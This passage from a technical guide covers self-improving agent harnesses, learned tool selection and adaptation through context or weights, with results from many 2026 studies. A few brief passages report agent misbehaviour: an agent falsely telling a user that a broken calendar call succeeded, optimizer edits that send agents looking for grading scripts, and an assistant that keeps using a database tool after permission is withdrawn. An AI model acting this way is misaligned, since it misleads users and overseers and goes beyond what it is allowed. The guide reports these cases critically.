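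Building a large store can use far more tokens than it saves on each question. If Anthropic's agents read each of the 420 million tokens of Stainless documents once to build the wiki, then at a saving of 20,000 tokens per question, it would take 21,000 questions to save as many tokens as that reading used.

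## Letting an agent revise its own harness

If Dana's assistant builds the database step into its test command, it doesn't have to find and follow a note about the step in later sessions. However, the command will keep running the step even after it becomes outdated, whereas a model can ignore an outdated note.

An agent can revise its system prompt, its skills, the instructions for its subagents, and the control code, which determines, for example, when a task is finished. A skill may be a page of instructions or a program the agent can call.

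### From a failed run to an edit

Suppose the assistant fails three refund tickets. A model reads the traces, which are full records of what the assistant saw and did, and finds that each time the assistant declared the work finished without running the tests. The model proposes changing the control code so that a task cannot end until the tests have run. The system then reruns the three tickets, along with some that passed before. If they all pass, it saves the edit as a new version, which later sessions load. If not, it keeps the old version and records what went wrong.

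*Harness Continual Learning* (2026) formalizes the same decision. A candidate harness stays separate from the deployed one until an evaluator has checked that it is valid, improves on the current problem, and preserves behaviour that used to work.

Testing an edit costs far more than writing one. In a case study in *VeRO* (2026), each run of the agent that proposed edits cost between $2.41 and $3.13. Running the edited agent once on the 89 command-line tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.0 cost about $180. Builders are therefore tempted to test on only a few tasks, or to run each task only once, and many bad edits are accepted as a result.

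All this assumes that the system edits between runs and can repeat its tasks. An agent can also edit its harness during a run. The edit takes effect at the next step, which is useful in a long task, but the agent can't test the old and new harnesses on the same situation. *Recurrent Harness for Agentic Continual Learning* describes a method between these two, called ReHarness. After each task in a stream, it rewrites the stored lessons that the harness retrieved for that task, based on what happened. This can correct an overgeneralised lesson soon after it misleads the agent. But ReHarness doesn't rerun old tasks, so a revision that harms performance on one of them is noticed only when a similar task arrives.

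### GEPA

GEPA, the prompt optimizer that lost its finance advice when it moved on to biology, edits between runs. Agrawal, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *GEPA*, give it a simple starting prompt and two sets of tasks, one to learn from and one, the validation set, for choosing among prompts. The loop goes like this:

1. GEPA picks a prompt from its pool and runs it on a few of the learning tasks.
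2. A model reads the prompt, the traces, the scores and any text from the scoring program, such as a compiler error. It works out which instructions led to the failures and writes a new version.
3. GEPA runs the new version on the same few tasks and discards it if the score doesn't rise.
4. If the score does rise, the new prompt joins the pool and GEPA scores it on the whole validation set.
5. When the budget runs out, GEPA returns the prompt with the best validation average.

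One of the tested systems answers questions by searching twice. Its starting prompt for the second search was a single line naming the inputs and the output. GEPA's version directs the second search at whatever the first one missed and includes an example. If the first search found the population of a small parish but the question is about the whole region, the second should look for the region.

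The choice of prompt in step 1 has a large effect. Suppose prompt A solves validation tickets 1 and 2, prompt B solves only ticket 3, and prompt C solves only ticket 1. GEPA drops C because A also solves ticket 1. It then picks A two thirds of the time and B one third, in proportion to the number of tickets on which each is best. A search that always started from the best prompt would never build on B, the only prompt that solves ticket 3. On four tasks with Qwen3-8B, always starting from the best prompt raised the average score by 6.05 points, while GEPA's rule raised it by 12.44.

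GEPA raised Qwen3-8B's average score across six tasks from 45.2 to 54.9, while training a LoRA adapter with GRPO raised it to 48.9. GRPO used 24,000 attempts per task and GEPA used about 3,900 on average, most of them to score prompts on the validation set. GRPO did better on competition maths, scoring 38% to GEPA's 32%.

### Meta-Harness

*Meta-Harness* (Lee, Nair and colleagues, 2026) searches over the harness's code as well as its prompts. The system keeps a folder for every harness it has tried, with the source code, scores and complete traces. A coding agent, Claude Code with Opus 4.6, looks through the folders with ordinary search commands and writes new harnesses. The system checks that each new harness runs, scores it on a set of search tasks, and adds a folder for it. A typical run tests about 60 harnesses over 20 rounds.

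In a text-classification experiment, the coding agent produced much better harnesses when it could read the raw traces. The median harness scored 34.6% when the agent saw only earlier code and scores, 34.9% when it also saw summaries written by a model, and 50.0% when it had the raw traces. The summaries probably left out the small details that explain a failure, as compaction summaries can.

One search on Terminal-Bench 2.0 shows how the coding agent used this history. The search started from an open-source harness that scored 64.4%. The first edit removed stray markers from the terminal output, and the second fixed a loop in which the agent running in the harness kept rechecking finished work. The scores fell to 58.9% and 57.8%. The coding agent noticed that both edits had also added prompt text about cleaning up, and concluded that this text was making the other agent delete things the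 task still needed. Without the text, the score rose to 63.3%.

Three more changes to the prompt or control code also failed. The seventh edit kept the existing behaviour and added one command, run at the start, that lists the working directory, installed languages and package managers. The output goes into the first prompt, which saves the model two to four steps of looking around. The resulting harness was the best the run had produced so far. The first two edits would have been much easier to diagnose if each had changed only one thing.

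The best evidence for the method comes from text classification, where the final scores come from separate test questions. The selected harness averaged 48.6% on three datasets, compared with 40.9% for the playbook system ACE, and added less than a quarter as many tokens to the context. On nine datasets not used in the search, it scored 73.1% and ACE scored 70.2%.

The evidence from Terminal-Bench is weaker, because Lee and colleagues used the same 89 tasks to search for a harness and to measure its final score. With Opus 4.6, their harness scored 76.4% and the harness the search started from scored 74.7%, a difference of one or two tasks. They checked the code for text copied from particular tasks, but this check can't remove the luck involved in picking the best of many candidates.

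### Continual Harness

GEPA and Meta-Harness restart the task each time they test an edit. Karten's *Continual Harness* describes an agent that revises its harness partway through a game without restarting.

The agent can create, change and delete three kinds of entry. Memories hold facts and guesses. Skills are Python routines that run in a sandbox, read the current screen, and either make moves or return a result. Subagents handle smaller jobs. From time to time a separate model call, the Refiner, rereads the raw record of the game. It can rewrite all three kinds of entry and the system prompt, but the model's weights stay frozen.

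The agent began *Pokémon Red* and *Pokémon Emerald* with no memories, no hand-made tools and no game-specific help. It reached early and middle milestones in both games about as efficiently as an agent with a harness people had built for the purpose. This is a good result, but it doesn't cover the later parts of either game.

Karten's group later tested the system on the 25 public games of ARC-AGI-3, a set of puzzle games with no stated rules or goal. Each game has several levels, and the score depends on how many actions the agent needs compared with people. The group made three changes for this test. The harness now rebuilds the prompt only after a move in the game, so that editing a skill doesn't interrupt the model's reasoning. The Refiner also runs whenever the agent finishes a level or loses. Every memory now has a confidence rating from 1 (an untested guess) to 5 (repeatedly confirmed).

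With Gemini 3.1 Pro, Continual Harness scored 20.54% and cost $774. Hermes-Agent, which can also save skills, scored 8.25% with the same model and cost $5,674. Saved skills produced 62% of the actions in Continual Harness. Hermes-Agent used 86% of its tool calls to run code and only 0.07% to save skills or memories, so it kept rewriting programs it had already written.

The explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't isolate it. Nobody ran Continual Harness with skills switched off, and one call to a skill can make many moves, which inflates the 62%. Each agent also played each game only once. If the games count equally, the 12-point lead equals the score from about three perfectly played games.

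Different stopping rules partly explain another gap between the two systems. On the levels each finished, Continual Harness used 1.48 times as many actions as people did, and Hermes-Agent used 15.3 times as many. But a Continual Harness game ended as soon as the agent exceeded five times the human number of actions on a level, so its average couldn't include slower successes. Hermes-Agent could continue for up to 10,000 actions, and it finished 70 levels to Continual Harness's 64. The longer limit probably didn't lower Hermes-Agent's score, but it must have added to its costs.

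Every game started with an empty harness, so the agent kept what it learned between levels but not between games. *Prime Agent* (2026) builds the same design into a general harness, where an entry belongs to one session unless the agent explicitly makes it global, which makes it available to later sessions. Every edit has a version number and a record of its trigger and intended effect, so a developer can test whether it worked and undo it if it didn't. The base prompt can't change. These features don't guarantee learning. Qwen used this harness in *Continual-ARC*, and its notes saved nothing.

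Karten acknowledges that the method works best with strong models and that misleading evidence can get into the harness. The group hopes to train open models to use and improve a harness over long runs. *WHALE* (2026) already combines weight training with harness search, using Meta-Harness for the search.

### Two rounds of improvement

A deployed agent needs to improve repeatedly without losing its earlier gains. *Do Agent Optimizers Compound?* (Wang, Kattakinda and Feizi, 2026) tested whether three optimizers could achieve this: RELAI-VCL, Meta-Harness and a version of GEPA that edits only prompts. All three researchers work at RELAI, the company that makes RELAI-VCL.

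Each optimizer started with the same GPT-5.5 agent and had 200 attempts to improve it on 12 hard tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.0. The researchers tested the resulting agents on those tasks and on ten new ones. Each optimizer then had another 200 attempts to improve its agent on all 22 tasks, followed by a final test. In every test, the agent had two attempts at each task. The table converts the published percentages into numbers of successful attempts.

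| Agent | 12 old tasks, after round 1 | 10 new tasks, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, after round 1 | All 22 tasks, after round 2 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Starting agent | 15 of 24 (63%) | 10 of 20 (50%) | 25 of 44 (57%) | not optimized |
| GEPA | 17 of 24 (71%) | 7 of 20 (35%) | 24 of 44 (55%) | 32 of 44 (73%) |
| Meta-Harness | 16 of 24 (67%) | 14 of 20 (70%) | 30 of 44 (68%) | 26 of 44 (59%) |
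| RELAI-VCL | 19 of 24 (79%) | 13 of 20 (65%) | 32 of 44 (73%) | 34 of 44 (77%) |

The new tasks after round 1 are the fairest test, because no optimizer had used them. GEPA's prompt made the agent worse on them, although it had helped on the old ones. Meta-Harness had made general repairs, such as recognising more reliably when a command has finished, and these also worked well on the new tasks.

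RELAI-VCL rejects any edit that breaks a task the agent could already solve. Wang and colleagues suggest that this rule also favours edits that work on new tasks, because a narrow trick is more likely to break something. The idea is reasonable, but the results give it little support, since Meta-Harness had no such rule and succeeded in one more attempt at the new tasks than RELAI-VCL did. In one caption, Wang and colleagues nevertheless credit RELAI-VCL with the only positive transfer.

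In the second round, every new candidate from Meta-Harness did worse than the agent it already had, yet the final agent included one of them. In *HERO* (2026), Meta-Harness instead keeps the initial harness if no candidate beats it, and in *WHALE* it returns the best harness from the whole search. Under either rule, the agent would probably have stayed at about 68%. This supports keeping the old version unless the new one is better, a basic form of regression control.

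The final scores come from tasks that the optimizers had just worked on, and only two attempts separate RELAI-VCL from GEPA. A third set of tasks would show whether GEPA's recovery to 73% came from real improvement or from memorizing more details. The study shows most clearly that a higher score on the tasks used for optimization doesn't guarantee a higher score on new ones.

A strict no-regression rule also needs repeated tests. Suppose an agent solves each of 15 old tasks 90% of the time. An edit that doesn't affect performance would pass all 15 in a single try only about 21% of the time ($0.9^{15} \approx 0.21$), so the rule would reject about four out of five harmless edits. A developer can avoid these rejections by running each task several times, or by rejecting an edit only when the drop is too large to be explained by chance.

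### Signs of a bad edit

Overfitting is sometimes visible in the prompt itself. After the first round, GEPA's prompt contained lessons that named specific Terminal-Bench tasks and gave the exact file paths their tests check. Customer names, ticket numbers or expected answers in a general prompt are also reason to suspect overfitting.

It can also leave no trace in the text. Suppose a search produces 60 harnesses that each solve exactly half of all tasks, and gives each harness one attempt at 50 tasks. A score then has a standard deviation of

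$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{50}} \approx 0.07$$

or 7 percentage points, and the luckiest of the 60 will typically score about 66%. The sign is a drop on tasks that the search never used. *WHALE* also ran each search example only once per candidate, so its search scores need the same caution.

Some harness edits look general but help only on the benchmark. RELAI-VCL's edits contained no task names, but they made the agent look for the scripts that would check its work, and the second round extended this search to more folders. Looking for tests is good practice in a real codebase, but on a benchmark it may reveal what the grader checks for, and most customers' requests have no grader. Rerunning the tasks without giving the agent access to the checking scripts would show how much of the improvement depends on them.

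Skills can conflict. Dana's assistant may have one skill that starts a local database before running the tests and a newer one that uses the in-memory database, both described as "run the shop's tests". Repeated attempts at the same ticket will then load different skills and get different results. Parts that work separately can also fail together. GEPA has an option called Merge, which combines prompts from different branches of its search. On an instruction-following test, Qwen3-8B scored 38.6% with GEPA alone and 28.2% with Merge added, below the 36.9% it scored with the original prompt. Agrawal and colleagues attribute the drop to the timing of the merges. Merge did help GPT-4.1 Mini on average, so a developer needs to test each combination.

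Instructions also tend to grow, since adding a lesson after each failure is easier than working out which old one to remove. In the RELAI study, GEPA's prompt grew from 5 lines to 103 and then 195. The model reads every line on every call, and irrelevant text can do harm. Agrawal and colleagues searched for harmless-looking additions that would lower a model's score. A few facts about honey, the Nile and sleeping dolphins cut GPT-5 Mini's accuracy on competition maths from 76% to 10%, mostly because the model began to print the answer template without filling it in. Ordinary clutter won't usually do that much damage. A warning sign is a prompt that gets longer each round while scores on new tasks stay flat. Deleting lessons one at a time and rerunning the tests shows which ones still help. Optimizers can also shorten text, and one edit in *VeRO* cut a checklist from ten lines to four.

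An edit may also stop helping when the developer replaces the model, especially if it made up for a weakness that the new model doesn't have. Many edits do carry over. Prompts that GEPA wrote for Qwen3-8B raised GPT-4.1 Mini's average by 9.0 points, compared with 12.2 points for prompts written for GPT-4.1 Mini itself. Lee and colleagues chose a harness for olympiad maths using one small model, and it improved all four other models they tried. But *Harness Self-Evolution*, a guide that summarises a 2026 study, reports that writing good harness edits and benefiting from them are separate abilities, so the model that writes the best edits may not gain the most from them.

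Finding this fault requires testing the new model in the original harness. Suppose the edits raised the old model's success rate from 60% to 72%, and the new model scores 75% in the edited harness. If the new model would have scored 78% in the original harness, the edits now lower its success rate by 3 percentage points, but the upgrade still looks like a success because the score rose from 72% to 75%.

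### One model, two scores

A benchmark score depends on both the model and the harness. In November 2026, ARC Prize's *Results* listed OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra at 100% on ARC-AGI-3. With the standard harness, it scored 70.3%, according to ARC Prize figures that Zvi Mowshowitz quotes in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (November 2026).

The adapted harness contained no hints about the games, though a gap of 30 points might suggest that it did. ARC Prize's *ARC-AGI-3 Leaderboard* describes a standard harness, in which the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and a Provider Adapter, which preserves the model's private reasoning from one request to the next and compacts long conversations.

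OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) shows how much a harness can affect a model's score. The official harness at the time discarded the model's reasoning after every move, so the model had to work out the game again each time from a list of past moves and brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest moves once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and replaced this cut-off with compaction, GPT-5.6 Sol's score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%, and the model used a sixth as many output tokens. OpenAI didn't publish a score for each setting alone, so it isn't clear which helped more.

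ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* compares the two harnesses on a different set of games, using a slightly older model at six levels of reasoning effort.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% |
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% |

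The amount of reasoning hardly mattered with the adapter but mattered a great deal with the standard harness, where low effort oddly did worse than none. The adapter was also cheaper at every level of reasoning. This model needs a lot of reasoning to learn a new game only when the harness keeps discarding that reasoning, so testing the standard harness alone would suggest that it always does.

The harness can change which model comes first. The results page lists Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, just behind GPT-6.2 Astra, but on the standard harness Fable 5.2 leads 79% to 70.3%, according to Mowshowitz's *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka* (November 2026).

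ARC Prize publishes both kinds of score because they measure different things. The standard harness gives every model the same simple interface and tests whether the model can decide what to write down. The adapter tests the model with the memory features its provider built for it. A company that will use those features should look at the adapter score. A company that needs to keep everything the agent remembers in readable notes, perhaps so that staff can inspect them or the company can change providers, should give more weight to the standard score.

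The same caution applies to Continual Harness. It scored 20.54%, far above the other harnesses in the comparison, but nobody tested Gemini 3.1 Pro with only retained reasoning and compaction. GPT-5.6 Sol reached 38.3% on the same public games with those two settings and no editable skills. Because the models differ, this doesn't show that the skills were useless, but a fair test of self-written skills would start from a harness that already retains the model's reasoning.

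## Carrying tool choices across sessions

An agent often has several tools that can do the same job. A record of results from earlier sessions, such as four timeouts from a code-search tool, can help it choose between them.

Developers often handle tool choice without any learning. They can give the agent a fixed list of tools, or have the harness search a catalogue for each request and pick the tool whose description fits best. Searching works with thousands of tools, but unlike a learned preference, which changes as results come in, the ranking for a given request stays the same even after repeated failures.

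### From results to a choice

After each tool call, the harness saves the type of task, the tool and its version, the outcome, and the cost in time or money. Suppose that by Friday it has this record for finding functions in the shop's code, including a newly installed symbol search:

| Tool | Successes | Failures | Estimated chance of success |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text search | 8 | 2 | 0.75 |
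| Symbol search | 3 | 0 | 0.80 |
| Code search | 0 | 4 | 0.17 |

With $s$ successes and $f$ failures, the estimate is

$$\hat{p} = \frac{s+1}{s+f+2}$$

This formula follows from a uniform prior, which treats every success rate as equally likely before the first trial. Symbol search leads on only three trials. Its true success rate has a 5% chance of being below 0.47, and the same limit for text search is 0.53. A cautious harness that ranks tools by this lower limit would choose text search.

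If the harness always chooses the tool with the highest estimate, it never tries code search again, so the estimate for code search stays at 0.17 even if someone repairs the tool on Tuesday. *A Component-Based Survey of Interactions between Large Language Models and Multi-Armed Bandits* (2026) treats tool choice as a bandit problem, in which an agent must balance using the option with the best record against learning about the others. One solution is Thompson sampling, which *Intelligently Weighting Multiple Reference Models for Direct Preference Optimization of LLMs* (2025) sets out in an appendix. For each task, the harness draws a random success rate for every tool from the range that is plausible given the tool's record, then uses the tool with the highest draw. Between text search and symbol search, it would pick symbol search about 64% of the time. It would pick code search on fewer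 than one task in 200, so the estimate for code search would be slow to reflect the repair.

Cost can change the ranking. If a failed call does no harm and the agent tries again, the expected cost of one success is the cost per call divided by $\hat{p}$. Text search at 2 cents a call costs 2.7 cents per success, while symbol search at 4 cents a call costs 5 cents.

### When the preferred tool breaks

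Suppose the harness settles on symbol search, which succeeds on 90 of its first 100 tasks. An update then breaks symbol search completely. After $k$ failures, its estimated success rate is $91/(102+k)$, which falls below text search's 0.75 after 20 failures. If symbol search had succeeded on 900 of 1,000 tasks, the harness would switch after 200 failures.

Discounting fixes this by giving old results less weight. Before adding a new result, the harness multiplies the tool's earlier counts by a number $\gamma$ slightly below 1. The total weight of the record then levels off at $1/(1-\gamma)$. With $\gamma = 0.9$, the limit is ten trials. A tool that works 90% of the time then has about 9 successes and 1 failure on record, however long its history grows.

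| Record before the update | Failures to switch, no discounting | With $\gamma = 0.95$ | With $\gamma = 0.9$ |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 90 of 100 | 20 | 3 | 2 |
| 900 of 1,000 | 200 | 3 | 2 |

But bad luck can also cause a switch. A tool that works 90% of the time has about a 60% chance of failing twice in a row at some point in 100 tasks, and about an 8% chance of failing three times in a row.

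A harness that tracks tool versions can start a new record as soon as a tool's version changes, instead of waiting for failures. *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, calls version tracking for stored tool records essential but "rarely implemented".

### Experiments with learned tool choice

*RATED* (Chen and Liao, 2026) tested a system much like the one above on a catalogue of 5,172 tools. A search model first finds the ten tools whose descriptions best match the request. The system then re-ranks them using each tool's past results on similar requests, with $\gamma = 0.95$ and a bonus for tools it has rarely tried. Partway through a simulated stream of requests, 30% of the tools the requests called for permanently stopped working. The table covers the next 3,000 requests.

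| Method | Chose a broken tool | Chose the right tool and it worked |
| --- | --- | --- |
| RATED without feedback from results | 19.4% | 78.7% |
| Up to three tries per request, no memory | 19.1% | 82.9% |
| Permanent ban after one failure | 1.9% | 80.2% |
| RATED | 2.9% | 82.1% |

Chen and Liao's headline result compares RATED with an older retriever that chose a broken tool 86.2% of the time, but that retriever was also much worse at finding the right tool. RATED without feedback is a fairer baseline. The record clearly prevents wasted calls compared with that baseline, but trying again succeeded slightly more often than RATED did. The record is therefore most useful where failed calls are slow, expensive or risky. The test also favours permanently banning broken tools, because none of them recover. RATED keeps its record for the whole stream, so a harness could save it between sessions,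 though the experiment has no separate sessions.

In *ToolMem*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2025) store written notes instead of success rates, which don't show what a tool is good at. One such note is that a particular image generator renders short text well. A model writes the notes from about 200 scored examples, sorts the notes into four levels of ability, and merges those that overlap. For a new task, the agent retrieves the most relevant notes and predicts how well each tool will do. Xiao and colleagues then tested whether these predictions ranked pairs of tools correctly.

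| Tools | No memory | Similar past examples | ToolMem |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Text generators | 6% | 9% | 27% |
| Image generators | 9% | 27% | 33% |

A coin toss would get half of these pairs right. The scores are so low partly because predicted ties count as errors, so some of ToolMem's gain may come from predicting fewer ties. A better test would break ties at random and include a baseline that always picks the generally stronger tool. The notes carry over to new tasks, but Xiao and colleagues built them once from existing scores, so the experiment doesn't show an agent learning from its own work. *EATS* (2026), a medical agent, does update its record. It looks up how tools performed in similar past cases, scores each tool use in the new case, and saves the scores for later cases.

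*AutoTool* (Jia and Li, 2025) learns which tool usually comes next. In one set of simulated science tasks, "go to" was followed by "look around" 88.7% of the time. When the last two actions make the next one predictable enough, the harness runs it without calling the model. Successful predictions strengthen the link between the actions, and failures weaken it. The harness starts with no links and builds them up from task to task. On three benchmarks, this cut model calls by 15% to 25%, with mostly small changes in task progress. Progress on household tasks rose from 39% to 53% with one agent design, but Jia and Li had also given that agent a recovery step after repeated failures. With another design, which lacked the step, progress fell from 48% to 45%.

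AutoTool saves money on routine steps but doesn't compare competing tools. It can also misapply patterns it has learned. For example, it tried to open a sink because agents often open things after walking to them. Jia and Li therefore limit automatic calls to 30% of all actions and never allow two in a row.

### Too slow or too quick to switch

A model can keep using a tool that fails, even when the failures are in its context. Ye (2026), in *Set-shifting Behavioral Test for Harnessed Agents*, gave agents three groups of interchangeable scheduling tools, only one of which worked at a time. The working group changed without notice during a 90-turn session. When it changed to a group that had never worked before, Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite did not call that group on 61% of turns. For GPT-5.5 the figure was only 18%, mainly because it often called several groups on the same turn.

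Ye then told the agents to reuse the last tool that had worked and to switch after a failure. GPT-5.5's score rose from 0.14 to 0.86 and DeepSeek V4 Pro's from 0.38 to 0.74, where 1 means that every call after every change went to the working group. Two weaker models hardly improved. These agents kept their full history in one resumed session and had no separate memory store.

"Switch after a failure" is a good rule in Ye's test because a failure there always means the agent called the wrong group. Real tools also fail by chance. In *Lessons from Luck*, Nakayashiki (2026) had 11 models write a lesson after a reliable tool failed once. A new session of the same model then chose between that tool and a worse one. The new session could see a log of at least 180 earlier runs of each tool, in which the better tool had succeeded 80% to 93% of the time and the worse one 50% to 70%.

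With the lesson in memory, the models chose the worse tool 11.6% of the time, versus 0.4% with an irrelevant fact in memory. The rate was 39.1% for Qwen 3.8 Max, while Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol never chose the worse tool. The effect was much smaller when the log included a statement that failures were independent. Without that statement, switching could be a reasonable response to a possible outage. Using the same writing instruction after successes and failures, and letting the models say that nothing needs to change, reduced the overall rate to 3.1%.

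Saving counts of each tool's successes and failures avoids most of this problem. A written lesson can make a single failure look like a rule. With counts, if a tool has worked on 216 of 240 runs, one more failure lowers its estimated success rate by only 0.4 percentage points if all runs are weighted equally.

### When a call succeeds but does the wrong thing

Tools change often. In *MCPEvol-Bench*, Liu, Hu and colleagues (2026) studied servers that use the Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to tools. Between the first and latest versions, developers modified 32.5% of the original tools and removed another 22.1%. Over 12 weeks, the share of remote servers that worked fell from 72.7% to 52.0%.

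*Experience Rot* (Xu, Yin and colleagues, 2026) studies tool changes that, unlike a broken server, don't return an error. In one example, a calendar service renames its "attendees" field to "guests", but an agent that has used the service before still writes "attendees". The service accepts the call and ignores the unknown field, so it saves a meeting with no participants, and the agent tells the user that everything went well.

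Xu and colleagues tested six models on simulated services. When the documentation didn't explain what a value meant, such as whether priority 1 was the highest or the lowest, agents with no experience succeeded 63% of the time. Agents that had used the current version of the service earlier in the same conversation succeeded 100% of the time, and those that had used the other version succeeded 23% of the time. In another test, agents wrote a memory file that the harness loaded into a new session. Success was 27 percentage points lower with notes from the other version than with notes from the current one.

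Discounting can't help if the harness counts every accepted call as a success, because the broken tool's record stays perfect. The harness has to check the result, for example by reading the meeting back from the calendar. Telling agents to check raised success from 46% to 91% when the documentation was complete and from 23% to 69% when it wasn't, for agents with the earlier task in their conversation. It also more than doubled the number of model calls, so a harness might check every result after a known update and only a sample at other times.

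Adding the service's version number to the memory file reduced the loss only from 27 points to 20, because the model still had to act on that number. A harness could compare version numbers itself and withhold the old note, as long as the service reports a new version whenever it changes.

### Preferences and permissions

A record can also reflect permissions that no longer apply. Suppose Dana lets the assistant write directly to the live database while it repairs refunds. The database tool succeeds almost every time and becomes the assistant's first choice for correcting orders. Dana later withdraws the permission. If she also removes the access, the assistant wastes time on calls that fail. But if she only tells it to stop, any calls it still makes will work, and each success will strengthen its preference for the tool she has forbidden.

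The harness should therefore remove the tools the agent may not use before it ranks the rest. It should also record permission errors separately from other failures. Otherwise, a tool that failed only because the assistant lacked access will keep a low estimate after Dana grants access.

### Testing with changed tools

To test a tool record, the evaluator lets the agent build one over several sessions, then changes the tools before the next session.

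| Change | What a good agent does | Sign of a bad record |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Rename a tool | Recognises the same function under its new name | Keeps calling the old name |
| Make a tool less reliable | Moves to an alternative after a few failures | Keeps using the old favourite |
| Remove a tool | Uses the next best one | Gives up or tries to call the missing tool |
| Add a better tool | Tries it and adopts it | Never tries it |

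The evaluator needs to test more than tool removals, because Liu and colleagues found that adding or modifying tools hurt agents considerably, while removing redundant ones made almost no difference. Renaming tools can also show where a record helps. *ScrambleToolBench* (Toh, Majumder and colleagues, 2026) gives tools meaningless names and reassigns some of those names between tasks. Four models completed on average 60% of five-task episodes without a persistent memory and 74% with one, although each model attempted only 20 episodes.

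An agent with no tool record should face the same changes, and both agents should also run with the tools unchanged. Suppose the agent with a record succeeds on 50% of the first 30 tasks after a tool change and on 90% of other tasks, while the agent without a record succeeds on 70% throughout. If the tools change every 200 tasks, the record raises average success from 70% to 84%. If they change every 40 tasks, it lowers the average to 60%. The two agents do equally well when the tools change every 60 tasks.

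The evaluator should define recovery before the test. Chen and Liao count a system as recovered when its success rate over 200 requests returns to a set share of its earlier peak. With 20% of tools broken, they set the share at 90%, and RATED took 1,603 requests to recover. With 30% broken, they lowered the share to 80%, and the recovery time was zero. The resources used in recovery also matter, including tokens, repeated calls and checks. *When Does Memory Help* counts every token that enters or leaves the memory system and measures whether agents check outdated memories before acting on them.

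Agents in these tests should gain their experience by doing the work. Xu and colleagues replaced the agents' own history with one the researchers had written, which included a step to check the result. The agents copied that step, which raised their success after a change from 46% to 88%. *Toward User-Conditioned Evaluation of Personal LLM Agents under Temporal Interventions* (2026) proposes making the same tool change for agents with different outdated memories, then scoring safety and skills as well as recovery.

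All these experiments used benchmarks or simulated tools, so they are weak evidence about deployed products. Chen and Liao leave live testing to future work. A company can gather some evidence about its own product by having the harness ignore the tool record on a small random share of low-risk tasks. The company can then compare results with and without the record, and the agent can try tools it has rarely used.

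## Choosing between context and weights

A builder can often save the same lesson as text or train it into the model. Most experiments test only one of these methods, so their results are hard to compare. Two 2026 studies each tested both on one small model, but their results seem to conflict on which works better.

### A stream of related tasks

*Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?* gave Qwen3.5-9B 109 tasks in four environments. The agent had to fix 22 bugs in xarray (a Python library), do 21 jobs involving files in AppWorld's simulated apps, take 22 measurements in a text-based laboratory, and repair 44 faulty queries on a financial database.

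The agent made 16 attempts at each task, which the researchers scored before it could learn from them. It then updated its context, its weights or both, and tried the task again, unscored, for more experience. It learned only from its own attempts and the environment's feedback. In each environment, every version of the agent faced the same five task orders.

In the context method, which was deliberately simple, the harness loaded up to about 76,000 tokens of transcripts from earlier attempts. The best of four policies for choosing transcripts kept one successful attempt per task and stopped adding more once the space was full. For weight updates, the system trained a LoRA adapter with either GRPO, which compares the rewards of several attempts, or SDPO, in which the model learns from a copy of itself that has seen the feedback.

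| Success rate (%) | xarray bugs | File jobs | Laboratory | Database | Mean |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No adaptation | 13.4 | 57.7 | 15.6 | 28.5 | 28.8 |
| SDPO | 16.8 | 44.8 | 19.2 | 27.8 | 27.1 |
| GRPO | 21.8 | 61.3 | 31.8 | 33.1 | 37.0 |
| Best context policy | 33.4 | 78.2 | 53.2 | 32.7 | 49.4 |
| Best context policy and SDPO | 35.2 | 76.8 | 50.2 | 30.6 | 48.2 |
| Best context policy and GRPO | 37.6 | 74.5 | 58.1 | 36.3 | 51.6 |

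Transcripts raised mean success by 20.6 points, while GRPO alone raised it by 8.2. A few transcripts were enough to raise success on the xarray bugs, where it reached 35.6% under a policy that also kept failures and had room for only about three earlier tasks. GRPO and transcripts were almost level only on the database, which had twice as many tasks as the other environments. The extra tasks may have given training more time to improve results.

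The evidence that GRPO improves on the best context policy is weak. Across the five task orders, adding GRPO to that policy changed mean success by −0.6, +2.5, +0.4, +6.7 and +2.3 points. With the policy that kept failures and stopped saving when full, GRPO added 6.3 points on average and helped in all 20 combinations of environment and task order. Training may therefore be most useful when the saved experience varies in quality.

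SDPO's poor result doesn't show which training method is better, because SDPO took three training steps per task and GRPO took eight, even though SDPO had more attempts to learn from.

All these agents had more to learn from than a deployed agent would. If every xarray bug were equally hard, 16 attempts at a 13.4% success rate would include at least one success about 90% of the time. An assistant that tries once would have a successful transcript to save only 13% of the time, and GRPO would have no other attempts at the same bug to compare that one with.

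### Fewer lookups and fewer checks

The transcripts seem to have helped mainly because the agent didn't have to rediscover its surroundings. In AppWorld, the agent with transcripts almost stopped looking up documentation. On the last laboratory task in one of the task orders, it inspected its surroundings 1.9 times per attempt and succeeded in all 16 attempts, while the agent trained with GRPO alone inspected them 5.1 times per attempt and succeeded in five.

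But the agent began to skip steps that a new task needs. On the database, it more often submitted a repaired query without running any query first. It solved more tasks but also submitted more wrong answers. When GRPO trained the agent with the transcripts in its context, the agent went back to running queries, while its lookups in the other environments stayed low. It also became more likely to rerun the same test before and after changing code.

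One AppWorld task shows the difference. The agent had to read a $119 electricity bill, split it equally among the user and three roommates, and request $29.75 from each roommate. The table describes each version's first attempt and counts the results of all 16 attempts. The transcripts here included failures.

| Version | First attempt | Successes out of 16 | Attempts that inspected the result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
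| No adaptation | Found one roommate and requested $59.50 | 6 | 0% |
| Transcripts | Found all three and requested $31.25 from each | 10 | 6% |
| Transcripts and GRPO | Requested $29.75 from each, then read the requests back | 16 | 44% |
| Transcripts and SDPO | Counted siblings as roommates | 0 | 20% |

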